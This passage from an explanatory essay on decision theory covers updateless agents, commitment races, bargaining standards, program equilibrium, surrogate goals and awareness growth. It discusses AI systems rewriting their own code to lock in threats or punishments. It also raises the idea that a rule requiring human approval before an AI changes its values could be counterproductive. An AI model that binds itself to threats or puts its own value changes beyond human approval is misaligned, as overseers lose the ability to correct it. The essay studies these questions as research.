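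A commitment can be just as arbitrary when a predictor is involved. Suppose Omega bases the mugging on a digit of π instead of a coin, with an even digit in place of heads. An agent that hasn't yet thought about the digit commits to paying if it starts with a probability of 0.5 that the digit is even, but commits to refusing if it happens to start at 0.95, which is above the cut-off of 10/11.

Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as though it had learned from its calculations whenever that helps it, as an updateless agent already does with Omega's demonstration coin tosses. But they do not yet know how to define an observation when the agent learns by thinking. They propose treating the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation, but a statement listing all of today's probabilities is much longer than any statement the agent has assigned a probability today.

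In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to assign probabilities to these very long statements, so that each change in the inductor's beliefs counts as conditionalizing on its new prices. One of his conditions, which the prosecutor's test also had to meet, is that today's probability for a claim must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. But an agent that was certain its prices would never change could also satisfy this condition, and would then be surprised every time they did. Demski and colleagues therefore regard the proposal as incomplete. They suggest further conditions, such as that an agent confident that a claim holds for every number should be confident that it holds for any particular number. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 with limited computation, but they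 have not proved it. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto did not produce a tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues describe the version of updateless decision theory it did produce as not very good.

Another commenter on *In defense of open minded UDT* suggests that the agent stay updateless about physical facts but update on logical ones. Such an agent would pay when Omega tosses a coin and refuse when Omega uses a digit of π that the agent already knows is even. An agent that had not yet calculated the digit would count that refusal as an expected loss of $45. However, the agent that refuses would not be stuck forever with its early mistakes in arithmetic.

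A third commenter doubts that any such line can be safe in general, because another agent could punish whichever kind of learning the line permits. Demski answers that he is willing to assume this won't happen in order to get clean results, as long as the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly when the assumption fails. Despite the objection, an agent with limited computation may still have reason to learn from its own calculations. Refusing to learn protects it from a predictor that would punish learning, but leaves it committed to beliefs it formed before it had time to think, which are likely to make it do worse in every problem it faces.

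## What goes wrong when agents hurry to commit first?

An agent that freezes its beliefs before it has had time to think will probably do worse in most problems. It may still do so if it fears that others will commit before it does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this fear can start a race that ends badly for everyone. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent doesn't care, for example, whether somebody deliberately put it in a bad position. The argument has five steps:

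1. An agent of this kind gives in to a credible threat if resisting would cost more, unless it expects giving in to invite further threats.
2. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in and not retaliate.
3. When two such agents meet, an agent that learns of the other's commitment adapts to it, so the one that has already committed gets the better deal.
4. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. Ceasing to update is like making many commitments at once, because it fixes the agent's response to everything it might later learn.
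5. Both agents would make better commitments if they thought for longer, but the race pushes each to commit sooner. They may then commit in ignorance of each other, and their commitments may clash.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, describes a simple case in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

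Suppose an agent that waits accepts whatever a committed agent leaves, two waiting agents get 50 each, and two committed agents get nothing. If the other agent commits with probability p, then demanding 60 is worth 60(1 - p) on average and waiting is worth 40p + 50(1 - p), so committing is better if p is below 0.2. The next table gives this cut-off for larger demands, and the results if both agents commit with exactly that probability, where neither would gain by changing.

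| Demand | Cut-off for p | Chance of a clash | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Both agents would have got 50 by waiting. Larger demands make the race more dangerous because an agent that waits can expect so little that it may as well risk committing. Optimistic agents can do even worse than the table shows. If each puts the other's chance of committing at 10 per cent, both will demand 60 and get nothing.

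### What "first" means

Who comes first in this race depends on what each agent has learned about the others, not on clock time. Kokotajlo explains that each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and at any point it yields to the commitments it has learned of so far. Suppose Alice seals a commitment in an envelope on Monday, and Bob makes his own on Friday without opening it. Their commitments can still clash, because each agent committed before learning of the other's commitment. Bob can even come first despite committing later, if Alice works out on Monday what he will do on Friday and adapts to it.

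Thinking can put an agent behind in the race, just as looking can. An agent that reasons about its opponent, or about game theory in general, may realise that the opponent will probably make a tough demand, and then find it best to yield. If the opponent could predict that the agent would yield, the agent would have done better to commit before thinking.

One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself just by changing its code, that some AI systems would be harder to retaliate against, and that concern for reputation might restrain them less. He also points out that people do make brutal threats, especially where there is no government. All this reasoning concerns idealized agents, and Kokotajlo calls his claims "weakly held".

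### When standards of fairness clash

An agent can commit too early even if it only wants to protect itself. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

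Both solutions measure what each side gains compared with having no agreement. The Nash solution is the split that gives the largest product of the two gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution first asks how much each side could gain at most, if the other gained nothing or more. It then picks the efficient split that gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum. (A split is efficient if no other split would make one side better off without making the other worse off.)

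Suppose A and B must divide 100 units of energy and get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all 100 units, but B can use only 50.

| Standard | A gets | B gets | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | The product, 2,500, is the largest possible |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 | Each gets two-thirds of the most it could use |

If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, they demand a total of 116.7 units when only 100 are available. Each sees the other's demand as bullying and has bound itself to fight. If each had adopted the other's standard, A would have asked for 50 and B for 33.3, and they would not have fought, though 16.7 units would have gone unclaimed. The standards differ on whether A's ability to use more energy gives it a stronger claim, and reasonable agents could disagree about that.

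### Why being updateless does not remove the problem

An updateless agent can still use what it learns. But letting its actions depend on what an opponent does helps in some encounters and leaves it open to exploitation in others.

Suppose Alice will divide 100 units with an opponent who is either stubborn or responsive. A stubborn opponent demands 60 whatever she does. A responsive one demands 60 if she would give in, but settles for 40 if she would not.

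| Alice's policy | Against a stubborn opponent | Against a responsive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Give way to a demand for 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Demand 60 regardless | 0 | 60 |

If Alice's opponent is stubborn with probability s, demanding 60 gives her an expected payoff of 60(1 - s), which is more than 40 if s is below one third. Alice would like to give way only to opponents who are truly stubborn. But if a responsive opponent knew this, he would have a reason to make himself stubborn before they met.

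She can't solve the problem by learning everything and only then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, an opponent can exploit the dependence; otherwise, she is following a fixed policy.

Alice therefore has to rely on her prior. Suppose she and Bob each put the chance of a stubborn opponent at 20 per cent. Each expects 48 from demanding 60 and 40 from giving way, so both commit to the demand. When they meet, each can see that the other is stubborn, but their commitments bind them to demand 60 anyway, and both get nothing. If Bob had put the chance at 50 per cent, he would have given way and they would have avoided the clash. No general rule can identify which information is safe to use, because that depends on what they believe about each other.

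DiGiovanni (2023) likewise argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that if two updateless agents each avoid letting their demands depend on the other's, they are back in a game of Chicken where both drivers move at once. He grants that an updateless agent may be able to avoid the mistake of hastily committing to a policy only because it has overlooked a better one. (Whether it should revise a commitment when it thinks of a new possibility is a separate question.) But even an agent that avoids this mistake would still have an incentive to make a demand that ignores the other side's.

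### Will capable agents see the trap?

A capable agent might avoid the race to commit first by making sure that nobody profits from demanding more than it considers fair. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and the first thinks $5 each is fair. If the second demands $6, the first can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The second then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it gains nothing by making the demand, however early it commits.

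The same policy works against an opponent that rewrites itself so that it can't back down. A commenter on the 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that refusing such an opponent punishes its earlier decision to rewrite itself. Agents that expect to be refused have no reason to rewrite themselves in this way.

This policy would also reduce the damage when A and B disagree about fairness. If A demanded 66.7 units, B would accept slightly less than three-quarters of the time, because 66.7 × 0.75 = 50. If B demanded 50 units, A would accept slightly less than two-thirds of the time. They would fight in roughly a quarter to a third of encounters, instead of every time.

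DiGiovanni answers that the policy prevents conflict only if nearly all agents adopt it, or if opponents choose their own policies in response to it. He doubts that either condition will hold. An agent that adopts the policy refuses to adapt to its opponent's demands for fear of exploitation, and its opponent may refuse to adapt for the same reason. Capable agents might all adopt the policy if one bargaining method were clearly best, but a method's success depends on which opponents the agent meets. Agents with different experience may therefore settle on different methods.

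He also distinguishes bargaining, where the sides disagree about which outcome to aim for, from problems like the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides want mutual cooperation and only need a way to reach it. In a comment under the post, he argues that skill at solving problems alone, or at cooperating towards an agreed goal, does not imply skill at avoiding commitment races. Greater ability may help agents find agreements, but it also helps them find ways to get more for themselves, much as a Go player who improves is no more likely to beat an equally improved copy. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objects to treating this as assured, especially for early AI systems that may have to bargain before they have thought much about the problem.

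### Rewarding others for being fair

A more ambitious reply is a rule that rewards others for making fair, easily verified commitments. The agent first looks for a plan that both sides consider fair. If there isn't one, it limits its opponent to slightly less than the opponent would have got under the agent's own standard of fairness. The opponent then does best by offering what the agent considers fair and making that offer as clear as possible. The agent can also study its opponent safely, since discovering a tough commitment doesn't oblige it to yield.

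Yudkowsky proposed a procedure along these lines, which DiGiovanni discusses. Each side first offers the split it thinks is fair. If the other side refuses, it offers a series of splits, each worse for itself and very slightly worse for the other side. In the energy example, A's offers start at 66.7 for A and 33.3 for B, then A's share falls quickly while B's falls slightly. B's offers start at 50 each, then B's share falls quickly while A's falls slightly. The two series meet just below 50 for A and 33.3 for B. This outcome wastes about 17 units, but neither side could have done better by making a larger initial demand, and both do much better than in a war.

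DiGiovanni objects that an agent may refuse to take part in the procedure. In his example, an AI called Clippy expects another AI, Friendly, to back down if they don't use it. Clippy also expects that agreeing to the procedure would encourage Friendly to demand more, because Friendly would have less to fear from a disagreement. So Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy took part, but Clippy may find it hard to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise.

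The 2025 post offered a simpler solution. It argued that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would have plenty of time to think, because they would only have to commit before simulating one another in enough detail to read each other's commitments. Each would then demand close to a fair share and attach a mild punishment to that demand. Suppose each side demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a percentage point for each point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, since 49 - 0.5 × (51 - 47) = 47.

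The losses grow quickly with the overlap. If both demanded 60 per cent under the same kind of rule, each would get 20 per cent, and if both demanded two-thirds, each would get nothing. The solution therefore depends on both sides guessing well.

On 13 April 2025, the author noted that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced by it, but still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. On 16 April, they described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might decide to yield to an immovable opponent if the opponent had become immovable without anticipating this decision. Yielding would seem to have no downside for the agent, because it would not encourage anyone else to become immovable. But it would reward agents that had rushed into a commitment without thinking, and the race to commit first could start again. The author now claims only that the mild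 punishments might stop a small overlap from escalating into disaster.

### Making commitments conditional

If each agent could see the other's commitment before its own took effect, it could make its commitment conditional on the other's. In work on program equilibrium, players submit computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing an action. A simple program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither gains by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then defect. Later versions try to prove or simulate what the other program will do, so that small differences in code don't prevent cooperation. But Kovarik and colleagues, cited in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), found that simulation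 can lower welfare by making new threats possible.

Conditional programs can still clash when the players want different things. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider two people whose AI assistants must agree on a time to meet:

| Slot that both assistants choose | First person gets | Second person gets |
|---|---|---|
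| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the two programs choose different slots, the players don't meet and both get 0. A rigid program always chooses its owner's favourite slot, and a flexible program does so unless the other program is rigid. If each player thinks the other will probably submit a flexible program, each does best by submitting a rigid one. The two rigid programs then choose different slots, and both players get 0.

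The AIs that demanded 60 per cent face the same difficulty. Each could promise to drop its demand if the other's turned out to be incompatible. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that each may stick to its unconditional demand for fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

Conditional commitments can also help when agents have secrets. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which one country offers to split territory with another without knowing how strong the other's army is. If the second country is strong, it could prove this by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack.

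Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and the second country would win with probability 0.7 if strong or 0.3 if weak. A strong country will accept 0.6 or more, and a weak one 0.2 or more. The first country gets 0.4 if it offers 0.6. If it offers 0.2, it gets 0.8 from a weak country, but it has to fight a strong one and expects 0.2 from the war. It therefore makes the low offer if it thinks the chance of facing a strong country is below two-thirds, and war follows if the second country turns out to be strong.

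The second country could instead commit to admitting inspectors only if the first had committed to leaving the weak point alone and giving a strong country 0.7. A strong country would then get 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it expects from war, and the first country would get 0.3 instead of 0.2. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments of this kind can support any achievable outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it while keeping their secrets from it.

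The theorem requires that players can verify both commitments and disclosures. DiGiovanni and Clifton say current systems cannot do this to the necessary degree. The theorem also allows many outcomes, so players may still commit to different ones.

### Delaying the moment when commitments bind

A shared registry could give agents time to notice a clash. It would record when each agent published its commitment, but the commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ended, the agent would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, which the registry would open once the delay was over. Of two agents, only the one that published later could make its decision depend on the other's.

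Suppose Alice publishes a commitment to dare in Chicken, and Bob publishes the same commitment one second later, before he has seen hers. They would crash if the commitments took effect immediately. With a one-minute delay, Bob can submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers. She keeps hers, so he swerves. They could also use the minute to look for a better deal, such as Bob paying Alice a small sum and both drivers stopping.

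Bob could still try to scare Alice by refusing to withdraw, but he now has a safe alternative that both of them expect him to take. Alice would also gain from publishing in the registry a second sooner, so agents would still race.

The hardest part would be getting everyone to use the registry, because an agent that could bind itself more quickly elsewhere would have a reason to do so. An agent could also defeat the purpose of the seal by announcing its decision early and handing it to a trusted go-between who would submit it unchanged. The registry could not help agents that predict each other's commitments without waiting for publication.

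### Making conflict less costly

Agents could also leave their demands alone and reduce the harm from a clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' strategies that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were, and makes at least one better off in some cases. If U(p) lists the players' payoffs from programs p, a change f must satisfy

U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p,

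with a strict improvement for some player and some p. For example, two sides that would otherwise go to war over territory could hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war.

Another method is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI that guards a factory comes to care just as much about an empty building next door. A rival who would have threatened to bomb the factory will prefer to threaten the empty building if bombing it is slightly cheaper. The AI is as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the factory survives.

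DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that renegotiate. Each program computes the outcome if both follow their original strategies. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they follow their original strategies. In the scheduling game, two rigid programs could agree to fall back on slot 3, giving each player 1 instead of 0.

They prove that each player will want to use some program of this kind if the player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and if it prefers to renegotiate when its expected payoff is the same either way. The players might still propose different improvements. But under similar assumptions, each will be willing to accept at least a fallback that gives every player the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, this fallback guarantees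 each player a payoff of 1.

In other games, the guarantee can be weak. In the energy example, it is 50 units for A and 0 for B, because every efficient split gives A at least 50 units and one gives A all 100. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players with some beliefs would do no better than this kind of guarantee.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort, but that the systems or their developers could rule these improvements out by mistake. For example, a developer might take the seemingly prudent step of forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center's research agenda includes testing whether AI models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements,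 and studying how developers could keep the option open.

Even a safe Pareto improvement can encourage agents to make larger demands, because they expect a clash to harm them less. Others may then refuse to take part unless they can verify that the demands are no higher than they would otherwise have been. An agent may be able to reassure them by adopting a surrogate goal before it makes any demands, while it still expects to suffer if a threat is carried out. An agent that has rushed to commit may therefore have lost the chance to do this.

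## Should a commitment hold when the agent thinks of something new?

An agent that hurries to commit may overlook a possibility. In Chicken, Alice planned to dare no matter what she saw because she expected the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Suppose it never occurred to her that some drivers always dare, and then she meets one. If she keeps to her plan, she will crash.

Philosophers and economists say that an agent's awareness grows when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered and so had given no probability. Alice then has to decide what probability to give the new possibility, and whether a commitment she made before she thought of it should still bind her.

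### Why conditionalizing does not help

Conditionalization can only rescale probabilities that the agent already has. Suppose the agent that wondered whether Jan was a liberal, a centrist or a conservative now learns the concept of a leftist. Its three old probabilities add up to 1, and still will after it conditionalizes on anything it had already considered, so no probability is left for the fourth possibility.

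Being unaware of an event is different from assigning it zero probability. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that an agent that assigns an event zero probability would be willing to bet its entire wealth against it. An unaware agent has considered neither the event nor its negation, so it has no belief about it to bet on.

Awareness can grow in two ways. In an expansion, the agent adds a possibility to its list, as with the leftist. In a refinement, it splits possibilities it already had, for example by dividing the left and the right each into libertarians and authoritarians.

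### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for such cases comes from Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. If P is the agent's probability before its awareness grows and P⁺ its probability afterwards, then for any two of the old possibilities A and B,

P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B).

Suppose the agent decides that Jan is a leftist with probability 1/4. The other three possibilities shrink in proportion:

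| | Liberal | Centrist | Conservative | Leftist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3/12 | 2/12 | 7/12 | none |
| After | 3/16 | 2/16 | 7/16 | 4/16 |

If the agent later learned that Jan was not a leftist and conditionalized, it would return to the first row, which explains the rule's name.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The agent maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, with the same attitude to risk. The discovery also doesn't change its preference between two acts that differ only in possibilities it already knew about. These assumptions fix the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, but not the probability of the new one. Karni and Vierø accept this and compare it to Bayesian theory, which leaves an agent's first prior open.

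The rule doesn't help Alice. She had considered only one kind of predictor and gave it probability 1, so she has no ratio to preserve, and any probability for the new kind would satisfy the rule.

The rule also has counterexamples. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) gives one in which you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give Bob and the landlord probability 1/2 each. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also give 1/2 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must keep their ratio of 1, the other tenant gets probability zero. It seems more sensible to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and let the probability of a tenant rise.

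Preserving only the ratios between the most specific possibilities, here Bob and the landlord, would fix this case but not a second one from Mahtani that has the same form. You think a fair coin has a lion on its tails side, so you give 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to the lion. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 1/2, and some of the lion's probability should move to Stonehenge, so the ratio of heads to lion has to change, although the ratio of landlord to Bob did not. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule can get both cases right.

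Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair, not just a warm friendship. Somebody then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, so it is reasonable for the ratio of their probabilities to change.

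A defender could split this into two steps, where first your awareness grows and the ratios stay the same, and then you learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing would prompt the second step. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead has the agent first revise its picture of what is possible and then extend its beliefs to the revised picture. He argues that Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of that revision before we can state a rule for the beliefs.

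Even a slight doubt about the prior can change the ratios. In an example like one of Schipper's, an agent is 90 per cent confident in a prior that gives some claim a probability of 1/2, and 10 per cent confident in a prior that gives it 2/3. It acts on whichever prior it trusts most. When its awareness grows, each prior can be extended in many ways that keep the old ratios. If the 90 per cent is spread evenly over ten extensions of the first prior, and the 10 per cent all goes to one extension of the second, each extension of the first gets only 9 per cent. The agent then acts on the extension of the second prior, and the odds of the claim move from 1:1 to 2:1.

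Pettigrew applies several arguments for conditionalization to awareness growth, where they lead to different conclusions. Some allow the agent to adopt any new probabilities at all, while others require it to stay implausibly close to its old ones. He concludes that rationality constrains the response to a new possibility much more loosely than the response to new evidence.

### A predictor who dares whatever Alice does

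Macé and colleagues add a second type of predictor to Chicken, one who dares regardless of Alice's policy. They call him crazy, but he may have misread her or committed beforehand to a standard of fairness she has never thought of.

Let p be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is of this type. If she always dares, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0, while a crazy one crashes into her and she gets -10. Always daring is therefore worth -10p on average. If she swerves when dared, both types dare and she gets -1, so she should plan to swerve if p is above 1/10.

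This p is Alice's probability before she sees the predictor's move. Suppose p is 0.05, so she commits to daring, and the predictor then dares too. A normal predictor would have swerved, so she now knows that this one is crazy and that she will crash if she dares. An updateless Alice dares anyway, because under her prior the policy of daring is worth -0.5 and swerving is worth -1.

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of the crazy type. She commits to daring, expects 0, and then sees the predictor dare, which she had thought impossible. Macé and colleagues assume that the sight brings the crazy type to her mind, though she might instead suspect that her eyes had deceived her. They describe different ways in which an updateless agent could respond:

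- A **closed-minded** agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan.
- An **ex ante optimal open-minded** agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given every possibility it now knows of. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those that fit what it has already done.
- An **unexploitable open-minded** agent does the same, unless revising its policy would let an opponent exploit it. In that case it keeps to its plan.

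An open-minded agent of either kind still does not conditionalize on the dare. If Alice conditionalized on it, she would swerve at any value of p. An open-minded Alice who decides that p should have been 0.05 dares and crashes, as a closed-minded Alice would.

Closed-mindedness is not always possible. If Alice discovers a rule of the game that forbids the move she had planned, her old plan gives her no guidance.

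### Optimal or immune to exploitation

Suppose that Alice, once she has thought of the crazy type, decides that p should have been 0.2.

| Alice | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | -10 | -2 |
| Open-minded, ex ante optimal | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | 0 | -10 | -2 |

A normal predictor who foresees that Alice would swerve will dare on purpose, to make her think of crazy predictors. She then gets -1 from him, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues count an agent as exploitable if some type of opponent does best by making it aware of something, after which the agent does worse against that type than it would have done under its old policy. Only always daring protects Alice from this, and always daring costs her 1 on average. **No policy in this game is both optimal by her present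 lights and immune to exploitation.**

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal agent because they think the unexploitable one gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. By continuing to dare, the unexploitable agent gains 1 against a normal predictor and loses 9 against a crazy one, so at p = 0.2 its expected loss of 1.8 exceeds its expected gain of 0.8. If Alice accepts the new prior and refuses to follow a policy that is worse by that prior, she has to accept that some opponents will exploit her. She is no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, because with the same prior she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited that too.

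This defence is weaker if the opponent can choose which possibilities Alice thinks of. Suppose she settles on p = 0.12 after the dare, and so swerves. The opponent might also be a bluffer, who dares but gives way at the last moment if Alice dares too. If she had thought of bluffers, given them a probability of 1/4 and kept the ratios between her other probabilities, p would have fallen to 0.09, and she should have dared. A normal predictor therefore gains by making her think of crazy drivers but not bluffers.

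### Paying for the same coin every week

Demski defends open-mindedness on broader grounds in *In defense of open minded UDT*. He uses a version of the counterfactual mugging in which Omega tosses a fair coin only once. The coin has landed against the agent, so Omega asks for $100 every week, forever. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid after losing the toss.

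Under the agent's prior, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 - ½ × $100 = $4,950 a week. This value is the same every week, so an updateless agent never stops paying. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000. Demski suspects that many people who would gladly pay once would feel foolish by then.

The feeling alone is weak evidence, since the case for paying every week is the same as the case for paying once. Demski's argument is about the prior. A real agent has to learn what problem it faces, so it needs a broad prior that includes many strange worlds.

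For example, suppose the prior gave a 50 per cent chance to a world run by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent finds itself on Earth, meets Omega, and refuses to pay, because refusing would have earned the lizards' reward. It will keep refusing no matter how much of Earth it sees, because it never updates its prior.

Demski suggests a condition called Eventual Learning. The agent acts as an updateless agent would, but with a prior updated on everything it had observed up to some earlier date. This date keeps moving forward but can lag far behind the present, so the agent can still pay Omega for a recent coin flip. But it eventually stops paying for the old coin flip and trying to please the lizards. Demski claims only that updatelessness can prevent learning in ways that seem bad, not that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

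Treating the two results of the coin as a bargaining problem could also limit the payments. Suppose the agent has $500, Omega will call five times, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two cases, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth if the coin had favoured it | Wealth as things are | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 million |
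| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4.2 million |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6.15 million |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6.1 million |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4.05 million |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. Demski calls this a toy analysis, and nobody has yet worked out a full theory along these lines.

An imagined critic in the essay objects that an updateless agent gives up money only when its prior contains a good reason to, and that learning makes an agent ignore such reasons. Demski answers that a reason in the prior is good only if the prior is good. The critic replies that an agent has only its own prior to judge by. But an agent can expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones without knowing what they will be. Suppose the designers of an AI want it to use humanity's prior and have narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe.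 They would want the AI to find out which is right, even though that means updating. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior to endorse.

This supports Macé and colleagues' view that Alice should not be stuck with a prior that left out crazy drivers. But Eventual Learning would change more than her response to new possibilities, because she would eventually treat the dare itself as evidence. A normal predictor who met her every week could keep daring her until she gave way, if he was willing to bear the crashes, whereas the open-minded Alice with p at 0.05 would never give way.

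### What a revocable commitment is worth

Alice's commitment works only if a normal predictor expects her to keep it, so any power to revoke it reduces its value. A critic of open-mindedness can argue that she should have estimated the mix of normal and crazy drivers at the start, used that estimate to decide whether to commit, and not reconsidered afterward.

Alice could not have estimated the share of a type she had never thought of, but she could have set aside some probability for drivers she had not imagined. If she had given them 0.15 and assumed that daring against them would end in a crash, daring would have been worth -1.5, and she would have planned to swerve. Philosophers disagree about such catch-all possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson avoid them and treat awareness growth as replacing one set of possibilities with another. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*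 that ordinary Bayesian theory handles awareness growth well, as an increase in the agent's ability to draw distinctions. Either way, a catch-all makes Alice more cautious beforehand but does not settle what she should do once she thinks of a particular new type.

It may be harder to say what Alice's reconstructed prior should be. She needs the probability she should have given to crazy drivers before she saw anyone dare, but she only thought of them because somebody dared. Macé and colleagues take the method for setting priors as given in their model. They mention the principle of indifference, which would give each of the two types a probability of 1/2, so Alice would swerve. But if she distinguished ten sorts of normal predictor, the same principle would put p at 1/11, and she would dare.

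Pettigrew gives a similar case. An agent assigns probability 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative, then discovers that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. It might reasonably move to 1/4 for each of the four categories, which raises the probability of liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. Pettigrew uses the case to argue against reverse Bayesianism, but it also shows how much a reconstructed prior can depend on which distinctions the agent draws.

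Mahtani's own account may help here. She argues that people often have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered, and that these attitudes show in how surprised they are when the possibilities come up. If Alice grew up among reckless drivers, the dare would surprise her less than if she hadn't, and she could reasonably settle on a higher p.

Reconstructing a prior also requires the agent to separate what it learned by observation from what it worked out by thinking. If it thinks of a mathematical claim and finds the proof at the same moment, it is unclear what probability it should have given the claim at the start. Opponents may also try to influence the reconstruction by binding themselves to outlandish strategies, which could make an open-minded agent take such strategies seriously. This would give opponents a new reason to race to commit first.

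### When would an open-minded agent close its mind?

An open-minded agent that can rewrite itself could make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would want to do so only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The environment responds differently to open-minded and closed-minded agents, all else being equal.
- The agent believes that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse.

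At p = 0.2, open-mindedness raises Alice's average from -2 to -1, so closing her mind to save computation would be better only if the computation saved were worth more than 1 to her. But she would have to make this choice before she had ever thought of crazy drivers. At that point she would expect never to see a dare, so the ability to think again would seem worthless to her, and even a tiny saving would favour closing her mind. She has a reason to stay open-minded only if she suspects that she has overlooked something. Macé and colleagues note that a rigorous treatment would need a model of what an agent expects to believe after its awareness grows, which they leave to future work.

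The environment matters only if the predictor reacts to more than what Alice would do. If p is 0.05, she would dare whether her mind was open or closed, so a predictor who reads her perfectly treats both versions alike. If p is 0.2, he treats them differently only because they would act differently, and the averages of -1 and -2 already include that effect. He could react to more than what she would do if he found a fixed plan easier to read. Suppose p is 0.05, and one normal predictor in ten wrongly expects the open-minded Alice to swerve, and so dares. Daring would then average -1.45 for her, and she would do better to swerve and get about -1. If she closed her mind and every normal predictor could see that she would dare, she would average -0.5.

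The last condition depends on whether Alice trusts her later self. Suppose she knows that she exaggerates any danger that has just frightened her. After a dare she would put p at 0.5, though on calm reflection she would have put it at 0.05. If she stayed open-minded, she would swerve and get -1, whereas if she closed her mind she would average -0.5 by the calmer estimate. She should then close her mind, much as Neth's agent refused a free weather report because it might misread the report. If she trusts herself to set the new prior sensibly, she doesn't have this reason to close her mind. Some predictors will still frighten her on purpose, but she can expect to swerve only when swerving is the better policy.

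## Do present AI systems have an updating rule that they could fix and show to others?

Alice gains by closing her mind only if she can really do so and predictors can tell that she has. The models assume that an agent has a definite rule, that something can hold it to the rule, and that others can find out what the rule is. Most AI agents today consist of a language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text, and a program that gives the model instructions, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Three processes can change how such an agent responds to evidence:

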